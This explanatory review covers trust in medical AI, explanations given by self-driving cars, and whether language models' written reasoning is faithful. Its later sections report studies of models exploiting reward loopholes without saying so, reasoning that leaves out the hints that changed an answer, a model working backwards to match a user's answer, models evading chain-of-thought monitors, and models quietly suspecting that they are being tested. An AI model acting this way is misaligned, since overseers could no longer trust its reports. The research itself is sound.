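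*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that suggests one of four treatments. The model adds up a patient's answers into scores much like those the psychologists already use, and shows the factors for and against each treatment and how uncertain the model is. The psychologists liked these features but would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as sorting patients before an interview, and only if it flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

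Both studies are small and used invented or prepared cases, so they record only what clinicians say they want. The Danish answers suggest that a good explanation can persuade clinicians to try a system, but that they still expect its track record to justify keeping it. Some of the Australian intensive-care staff went further, saying they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

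### What patients want

Patients may prefer other kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which doctors and people standing in for patients judged explanations of a diagnosis. Both groups valued accounts of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the doctors were. Similarly, in the only study in the imaging review that randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map. To make a counterfactual image, the software alters a scan until the model changes its answer.

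A counterfactual is easy to follow, which may explain its appeal, but it is less useful to a patient than to a loan applicant. If a patient is told "If your mole had only one colour, the system would have classified it as harmless", she can't change the mole's colour, though the explanation might help her understand why the doctor wants to remove it.

Patients also seem more willing than doctors to accept AI in medical care. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) reports that most Americans surveyed were comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their health as long as humans kept oversight. These patients rely on doctors as the safeguard, so doctors need to be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

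### The condition in US law

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's guidance asks developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in testing.

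The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the melanoma system would need FDA review however good its explanations were. A tool like the HIV prototype, which works from patient records, might qualify.

Doctors may miss an error in an AI's recommendation even when they can review the basis for it. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) recalls that heat maps did little to help clinicians misled by a biased model, and describes a more recent trial in Lahore. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and access to an AI's suggestions. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in three of the suggestions. In one case, the patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles, but the AI suggested the nerve disease ALS and cited an electrical muscle test that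 was not in the file.

A doctor could have caught that error by looking for the test, which is the kind of review the law refers to. Yet the doctors given flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. The planted reason used familiar medical terms, which make a claim easier to check but also easier to believe without checking.

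### Trust earned by results

A health service can also base its trust on what happens to patients. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI.

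The AI in this trial explained very little. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and it marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. The marks showed radiologists where to look, but the AI, unlike the melanoma system, did not name the features that made those areas suspicious.

These results are a far better reason to adopt a system than a quarter of a point on a trust scale. Together, the AI, radiologists and reading rules found more cancers in real women, but the trial does not show whether the marks helped, because no group worked without them. Good results in Sweden also do not guarantee good results with different scanners or a different population. The model may do badly for one group of patients even when its overall results are good, and a hospital would find this only by checking its results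 for each group.

A good record also doesn't show a radiologist which of today's marks are false alarms. An explanation might. Researchers could test this in a screening trial by giving every radiologist the same AI, showing named features to a random half of them, and counting the missed cancers and false alarms in each half.

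## Self-driving cars that say why they act

A passenger in a driverless car can check an explanation more easily than most of those clinicians could. If a voice says the car is braking for a pedestrian, she can look for one through the windscreen. She can seldom act on the explanation, because she isn't driving, but companies and researchers hope it will make her trust the car.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

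Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated self-driving car, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Some showed routine driving, such as overtaking a cyclist, and others emergencies, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each participant saw nine situations, each in three versions. The car drove identically and without mistakes in all three, and only the explanation changed. The explanation appeared in writing on the dashboard while a computer voice read it aloud.

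When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants rated the car and the explanation. They also chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves. The researchers converted these choices to a scale from 0 to 10, so a score of 3.65 means that 36.5% chose to rely on the car.

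| Mean rating, from 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong about why | Wrong about what and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Choice to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The researchers were surprised that confidence in the driving (last row) fell by 45% between the first column and the third, although the driving was the same. It fell by almost a further half point when the car would have crashed if it had done what the explanation described.

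This may be a sensible reaction. A passenger who hears "cyclist" when she sees a pedestrian may conclude that the car can't tell them apart and could make a worse mistake at the next crossing. She would be right if the process that steers the car also produced the explanation, but if separate software wrote it, the mistake would reveal little about the driving. In this experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations.

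The car always drove well, so relying on it was always the better choice. The wrong explanations led participants to take control more often, but even with accurate ones they did so nearly two-thirds of the time. Participants relied on the car less in situations they considered dangerous. When two situations seemed equally dangerous, they relied on it more in the one that seemed harder to drive, perhaps because they doubted they could do better than the car.

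Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies should deploy explanations only if they are confident that the explanations are accurate. The experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none, because every video had an explanation.

The participants were also unusual. Their average age was 23.6, nearly three-quarters were women, and some were students earning course credit. They watched short videos online and were in no danger. Each saw the same situation three times, which made the errors easy to notice, and two-thirds of the explanations were wrong. A real system that made mistakes so often would probably never reach the road. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before, though they felt that they understood the cars' decisions less well.

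### When to explain, and in how much detail

Passengers seem to want to hear the explanation before the car acts. For *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator built around a real car. Each person took four automated drives of six to eight minutes, and each drive included three unexpected events, such as a detour or an approaching police car. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance, and on a third, within a second afterwards. On the remaining drive, the car explained what it planned to do and then asked for permission.

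Trust was highest when the car explained an action before taking it. Explaining afterwards produced no more trust than silence. On average, the two drives with explanations but no request for permission did not produce more trust than the silent one. Anxiety did not differ significantly between any of the drives. Each drive had different events, which could explain some of the difference in trust.

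Asking for permission gave people more control but did not raise their trust ratings above those for the silent drive. They considered the car that asked less intelligent than the one that explained its action before carrying it out. These trust ratings differed from people's rankings of the four drives by trust, in which asking for permission came about level with explaining in advance.

Du and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which the explanations came before the car acted and people still did some of the driving. Drivers felt most positive when they heard only why the car was acting, but they drove most safely when they heard both what it was doing and why. They drove least safely when they heard only what it was doing.

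Detail matters too, mainly because it exposes mistakes. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) at Oxford gave 39 people virtual-reality headsets and took them on three simulated drives of about four minutes each. On one drive the explanations were vague, with "vehicle" or "road user" for a cyclist and "traffic sign" for a red light, which hid any mistake the car's sensors had made. The explanations on the other two drives were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving.

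| Mean rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People felt no safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right. When half the specific explanations were wrong, people felt less safe than when only one was wrong, and more anxious than on either of the other two drives. Their wish to take over was also clearly stronger than when the explanations were vague, but the difference from the drive with only one wrong explanation could have been due to chance.

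One mistake in 22 did no visible harm, so passengers may forgive an occasional error more readily than the video experiment suggests. Some even credited the faulty car with stopping in the right places. Others found that its mistakes made work for them. One wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions.

These results give a company with poor sensors a reason to keep its explanations vague, since vague ones would make its passengers less anxious. Its engineers would still need specific explanations. Mistaking a van for a bus may not matter, but a car that confuses a cyclist with a motorcyclist may plan badly, because the two can move very differently.

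### From camera images to a planned path

The explanations in these experiments came from researchers or from software outside the driving system. The AI chipmaker Nvidia has built driving models that write a reason and plan a path in a single system. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the steps in an early version.

1. The model receives recent images from the car's cameras and a record of how the car has been moving. It converts each image into about 160 lists of numbers that a language model can process.
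2. A language model uses these to write a short text that Nvidia calls a chain of causation. It names a driving decision and the things that led to it, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is on the crossing.
3. A smaller network plans the path. It starts with random steering and speed commands and refines them in a few rounds, using what the language model has computed from the images, the car's past motion and the text.

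The path covers the next 6.4 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. For each step, the model chooses an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends). Roughly:

new speed = old speed + 0.1 × acceleration

change in direction = 0.1 × speed × curvature

If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the model outputs an acceleration of −2 at every step, the speed falls by 0.2 each time. The car stops after 50 steps, which take five seconds and cover 25 metres.

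The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, 70 of them spent writing the text. Nvidia accepts this delay because it found that models trained with the text drove better. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six planned paths was on average 0.87 metres from the one the real car took, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% of them, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

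### How Nvidia made the training text

Nvidia needed many examples of driving that included the reasons for the car's actions. Existing collections often contained vague advice to be cautious, or reasons such as "sunny weather" that had nothing to do with what the car did. Some of the reasons were events that had not yet happened when the car acted, because the person or model writing the text had seen the whole video.

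To prevent this, Nvidia chose clips in which the car clearly made a decision and marked the moment about half a second before the car began to react. Annotators first watched only the two seconds before that moment and listed anything that might matter, such as a stopped truck or a red light. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the decision from a fixed list, and wrote a text linking it to causes they had already listed. A second annotator checked each text.

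People can't do this quickly enough for the 700,000 clips Nvidia used, so language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the texts by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also assessed the texts by answering true-or-false questions about each decision and its causes. Its assessments agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

The method keeps future events out of the reasons, but an observer still writes each reason after seeing what the driver did, without asking the driver. The texts are therefore plausible accounts of human driving, and a model that learns to write similar ones may not have learned to report how it chose its own path.

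### Training the text and path to agree

After the model learned from these examples, what it wrote sometimes didn't match the path it planned. At a stop sign, it wrote that the car should stop and then drive on, but it planned a path on which the car stopped partway and stayed there. Nvidia tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

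To score agreement, a program translates the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and works out from the text what the car is supposed to do. The output scores 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. It scores 0 if they don't, or if the program can't identify a decision in the text. Suppose the model produces six outputs for a scene and three of them match. The average score is 0.5, so the three matching outputs are above average and become more likely, while the other three are below average and become less likely.

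Nvidia combined this score with two others. For one, a separate AI model scored the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation. The other assessed the path, with penalties for collisions and jerky movement. The results come from a small version of the model.

| Training | Quality of text, 0 to 5 | Agreement of text and path, 0 to 1 | Distance from the real path | Close encounters |
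|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows a risk of training a model to give better explanations. Rewarding the text alone made it much more convincing to the AI judge, but the car's actions then matched the text less often. Adding the reward for agreement between text and actions raised the match to 85%.

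That figure should be treated with some caution because it apparently comes from the same kind of rule that supplied the reward. The rule also checks only what the car does. If the text says the car is braking for a cyclist but the path brakes for a pedestrian, the two still count as matching. In the video experiment's terms, the rule catches explanations that are wrong about what the car is doing but misses those that are wrong only about why. The text-quality score should catch some of these errors.

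### Whether the text steers the car

The text and the path can also agree without one influencing the other. The network that plans the path has access to the images as well as the text, so it could plan to brake because it detects the pedestrian, while the language model separately writes a sentence about her.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a driving model's reasoning text changes its path. They tested four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the camera images the same and gave each model an altered version of its own text. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to say that the truck was on the left and the car should move right.

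A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of the meaning = change in path after altering the meaning − change in path after paraphrasing

For comparison, Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. As an invented example, if altering the text's meaning moved a path by 0.5 metres, paraphrasing the text moved it by 0.2 and blanking the cameras moved it by 6, the meaning would account for 0.3 metres, a twentieth of the effect of losing the images. In the real results too, changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras, and they concluded that the models' reasoning was only weakly connected to their driving. The copy of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned from examples alone, but Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained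 with reinforcement learning.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, so a text could have a much smaller effect and still matter a good deal. It is also safer for a car to ignore a false text. If the cameras show a truck on the right and the text puts it on the left, following the text could cause a crash. But a model that ignores false texts may also ignore true ones, in which case the text is not the reason the car acted.

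The researchers therefore ran a second test without a false text. They used image-editing software to erase the object a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. If a cyclist really was the reason for slowing down, the text should stop mentioning the cyclist and the car should slow down less. This test also contributed to their conclusion that the text is a poor guide to why the car acts as it does.

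The earlier paper *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) similarly argued that driving models learn to plan from text supplied with the images, and that their written reasoning is a plausible by-product. In one test, the researchers put false information in the text they gave GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. It described the scene correctly but then planned a path that followed the false information.

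This could be true even though Nvidia found that models trained with reasons drive better. Learning to write about the truck may teach a model to pay attention to trucks, which would improve its path even if the path does not depend on the sentence it writes. Nvidia compared models trained in different ways, whereas Manalu and colleagues changed the text of an already trained model.

A model may also fail to understand what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes. In one scene, a car is approaching a green light, a pedestrian is standing by the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light is the reason the car keeps going, the pedestrian would matter only if she stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing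 would get about 46%, and four models did worse than that.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan a new path after an imagined change, such as the light turning red. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths. Some models barely changed the path, and others changed it far too much. The comparison included so few models that it could have missed a modest link between the two skills, but a model that answers correctly about a scene can still plan a bad path.

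The same doubt applies to language models' written reasoning in general, but in a car it also complicates crash investigations. An investigator who finds "slowing for the cyclist" in the car's records can't assume that the cyclist affected the car's path. She would learn more by rerunning the model on the recorded images with the cyclist removed.

### The 2026 version

Nvidia's newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is much larger, with 34 billion weights. The part that interprets the scene and writes the text has 32 billion, and the part that plans the path has two billion. The model can use up to seven cameras, which together cover every direction. It can also answer questions about a scene and draw boxes around the objects it mentions, so a developer can check, for example, which cyclist the text refers to.

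According to Nvidia, the best of the new model's six planned paths was on average 0.911 metres from the real path on 1,434 difficult examples, compared with 0.916 metres for a smaller model from the previous generation. Its reasons scored 0.433 on a test of driving explanations, up from 0.414 but below the 0.502 of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. The new model also did somewhat better than the older one in simulation. Nvidia's announcement gives no score for how well the model's stated reasons match its planned paths.

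Developers are meant to use the full model to train smaller models that fit on a car's own chips, to assess other driving systems and to label recordings. It is not meant to run in a car itself, as The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out. When it labels a recording, it normally receives the path the car went on to take, so it is explaining a known decision.

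The text is better suited to these uses than to reassuring passengers. A developer can compare thousands of texts with the videos and discard the bad ones. A text that helps her find a badly handled roadworks scene is useful even if it did not affect the car's driving. A smaller model trained this way would need its own tests, because it might lack whatever connection the large one has between text and path.

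### Whether passengers want explanations

Kaufman and colleagues start from the view that distrust of how self-driving cars make decisions is holding back adoption. Nvidia is acting on a similar view, according to The Next Web, which adds that a car that can justify a swerve should be easier to certify and to defend in court. Tesla and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already show passengers some information about what the car is doing.

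The experiments give only indirect evidence that explanations would attract more passengers. When Kaufman and colleagues asked people what had influenced their choice to rely on the car, accurate explanations averaged 3.9 to 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for driving ability. But only the explanations changed between versions, so people paid attention to them. In a real taxi, the driving varies too. Some of the Oxford participants commented on the driving without being asked. One stayed calm on the drive with the most errors because the car did not go too fast, and another was startled by the steering wheel turning by itself.

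Only two of the 39 Oxford participants had ever been in a self-driving car. Explanations may matter most on a first ride and become tiresome by the twentieth, but an hour-long study can't show whether that happens. A regular passenger might still want an explanation when the car does something odd, such as pulling over on an empty street. The simulator study that found a benefit from early explanations used such unexpected events.

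Repeated rides are better evidence of trust than a rating after a short video, although people may also return because the taxi is cheap or the only one available. A taxi company could control for price and availability by showing explanations to a random half of its new passengers and comparing how many in each group book again over the following months. It could also count how often each group calls for help or ends a ride early.

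Such a trial would measure how explanations affect business, and a company could pass it with explanations that sound plausible, whether or not they are true. The number of serious crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers on similar roads, is far more useful to a passenger deciding whether to get in. She can't work that out from what she sees on the road, so the company or a regulator has to publish it.

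## Whether a language model's written reasoning is true to how it answered

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the calculation inside the model and reports that the model had used a different method.

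To add 36 and 59, the model had done two calculations at once. One estimated the sum, adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get about 92. The other found only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 nearest to 92 is 95.

The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers fitted the data, and nothing in that process required its method to match the explanation. The explanation was plausible, and people could use it to check the sum, but it was not faithful to how the model had added.

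To trace the calculation, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable copy of the model out of 30 million "features", each responding to something like "ends in 9" or "Texas". They mapped which features affected which, then tested the map by changing features in the original model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed its Texas features and switched on the California ones, it wrote "Sacramento". They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

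Written reasoning looks like the kind of explanation people want, because it uses sentences instead of points or colours, addresses the question the person asked, and needs no extra software. The model in the addition example explained itself only after answering, but many newer models write their reasoning first. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning could help produce the answer. Researchers have therefore tested whether reasoning written before the answer is any more faithful.

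### Asking the same question with a hint

The usual test needs no access to the inside of the model.

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. They check whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the hint.

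Suppose a model changes its answer to C when the prompt says that a professor favors C. If the written reasoning gives only the merits of C and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer. Reasoning that mentions the professor passes this test, but passing proves less than failing, because the rest of the reasoning could still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

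In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues nudged two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, towards wrong answers, for example by showing them worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the nudged answers, and only one mentioned the nudge.

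Companies then began training "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

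A second experiment in the same paper gives stronger reason to doubt that reading a model's reasoning will catch cheating. The researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the task, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

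### The 2026 measurements

*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the hint test on a much larger scale, with 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint (29%), the model switched to the answer the hint suggested.

Some of those switches would have happened without the hint, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model changes its answer on 12% of reruns without a hint, with the changes spread evenly over the three other options. It would then land on the hinted option by chance in 4% of runs. If 29% of runs with a hint end there, chance accounts for about one in seven of them, and a faithful account of those runs would not credit the hint. Chen and colleagues adjusted their rates for this, while *Lie to Me* counts every switch to the hinted answer.

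*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives results for 12 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download and run). It separates the reasoning a model writes first from the answer that follows.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

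The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 88% of cases and in their answers in about 33%. The gap was widest for hints that appealed to consistency or offered improperly obtained information. In more than 90% of those cases, some models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer.

The rise from 25% or 39% to 88% may overstate the progress, because the models were different and the researchers may have counted differently. *Lie to Me*, for instance, accepts any explicit reference to the hint. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then settles on C would pass, although a reader would conclude that the professor had made no difference.

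Most of these acknowledgements appear in reasoning text that many users never see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the full reasoning and displayed a summary written by a model. Anthropic switched to summaries for most of its Claude 4 models in 2025, whereas DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning in full. A summary can omit a hint that the model mentioned in its full reasoning. The figures in the table do not cover summaries.

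A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes both when asked whether one thing was larger than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid step that they presented as valid.

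To test whether the models had failed to notice these bad steps, the researchers had them mark their own solutions in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed one, which the researchers took as a sign that the strongest models know when they are cheating. It may have recognised its own errors, but it also found fault with 40 of the other 56 solutions.

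### When the model has to write the steps down

A hint test may be an unfair way to judge written reasoning, because a model needs no reasoning to copy an answer from a professor. Harder tasks can require written steps, because a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, which limits how much it can calculate at once. To multiply two long numbers, it usually has to write down partial results and use them in later steps, as a person does on paper. The partial results are then part of the calculation, so a reader can see some of how the model worked out its answer.

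*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic study by Lanham and colleagues, tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. On some tasks, such as mathematical word problems, this often changed the answer, so the missing text had mattered. On easy science questions it hardly ever did. Researchers who altered the written reasoning of driving models also found little effect on the planned path.

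In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the bad behaviour in earlier tests difficult enough that a model had to reason in writing to carry it out. The written reasoning then revealed the behaviour, unless the researchers gave the model substantial help, such as a detailed strategy for hiding the behaviour. The research organisation METR also reran the hint test in 2025 with hints that the models had to work out, and found that the reasoning almost always revealed that the models had used them.

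This is good evidence that a model's text will show a long calculation it could not do without writing it out, but the text may not show why the model did that calculation rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not compute that cosine internally. It wrote a series of steps in which the cosine came to about 0.8, and so reached 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 inside the model back to the user's answer. The model had worked backwards from 4 to find a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, although its written steps presented 4 as the result of the calculation.

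A bank that used a language model to assess loans could not rely on the model's written reasoning to include everything that affected its decision. The model might need to write out an applicant's income, debts and repayments to calculate what she can afford, and that arithmetic could be faithful to how it reached the figure. But her postcode could still have led it to assume a higher cost of living, without appearing in the text.

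Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks than before. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what their reasoning looks like. Both abilities make written reasoning less revealing. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to their design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase their control over their written reasoning.

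OpenAI calls both measures imperfect because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. Its researchers still expect that reading the reasoning will reveal less as models improve. The newest models fit that forecast. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 2025 experiments therefore support trusting a model's written reasoning on tasks that are hard for that model, but not everything a newer model writes about a task it could do without writing out its reasoning.

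### Translating a model's activity into text

Since a model's own account of its reasoning may be unfaithful, researchers can also read its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while it works. Older tools describe an activation as a mixture of entries from a learned dictionary, and researchers have to label the entries afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use plain English instead of a dictionary. One copy of the model puts an activation into words, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from those words.

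The rebuilding provides a score:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the average activation)

A paragraph scores 1 if it allows a perfect copy to be rebuilt, and 0 if it is no more useful than guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the paragraphs gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

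A paragraph can score fairly well by describing what the model read, without describing what the model did with it, so the score is less impressive as a measure of explanation than it sounds. Before the main training, the researchers taught the first copy to summarize the text the model had read so far, and the second to rebuild activations from such summaries. After this training alone, the two copies scored between 0.3 and 0.4. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* similarly objects that a description may be enough to pick out an activation without explaining anything.

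### Checking the translations

Because a good score is not enough, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the paragraphs included information they knew an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from a conversation. Results on five such tests improved during training, though one rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the original conversation would probably also do well on these tests, so they are better for comparing versions of the tool than for proving that it correctly describes what is in a model's activations.

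The two copies might also have developed a private code that hid the real information in word choice or the order of the points. To check, the researchers paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A stronger test changes the explanation and looks for a change in behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after giving it background instructions that contained a formula rewarding even ones. It almost always produced an even number and never mentioned the reward. The paragraphs did mention it. The researchers then edited them so that "reward" became "penalty", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and took the difference:

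push = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

When they added this push to the model's activations at one point in the instructions, the model chose odd numbers much more often. A random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not contain the word "odd", so the paragraph had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. Explanations made from the model's own reasoning are rarely tested this directly. In a similar experiment with a poem, however, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

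The researchers also compare the paragraphs with other evidence. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The paragraphs suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own figure, though a user might reasonably suspect that it had made up the tool's result. The researchers then traced features, as in the addition example, and found the same explanation.

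### How often the translations are wrong

False statements remain common in the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check them against the text that Opus 4.6 had been reading. Statements about a general theme, such as "historical records of a Korean dynasty", were accurate more often than names or quotations. A paragraph might name a chronicle that was not in the text. Statements that recurred in the paragraphs for several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and distrust details.

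That check works only for statements about the text, which anyone can look up. There is no such record for checking a statement that the model "suspects a trick", and if the tool invents a chronicle, it may also invent a suspicion.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly level as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which tests the method on three families of open models, reports that the paragraphs became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained a growing number of unsupported details. The paper proposes training the tool to describe the range of activations that would fit a paragraph, instead of rebuilding a single one. This kept the gains while limiting the growth in invented details.

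Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a new form of the hint test to check whether the autoencoders' paragraphs reveal that a hint misled the model, which the model's own reasoning may omit. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Using activations from several layers and points in the text helped, as did changes that reduced false statements.

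### What the translations have revealed

Anthropic uses the method mainly to find out what its models don't write down during safety tests. One test checked whether Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The model never wrote that it suspected a test, but Anthropic found signs of that suspicion in the method's paragraphs for 16% of the runs. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

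The researchers sampled 50 points in each run and counted the run if even one paragraph mentioned a test. A tool that wrongly mentioned tests in one paragraph out of 200 would therefore flag about 22% of runs. The low figure for ordinary conversations makes an error rate that high unlikely in general, but the tool might make this error more often when the text resembles an exam.

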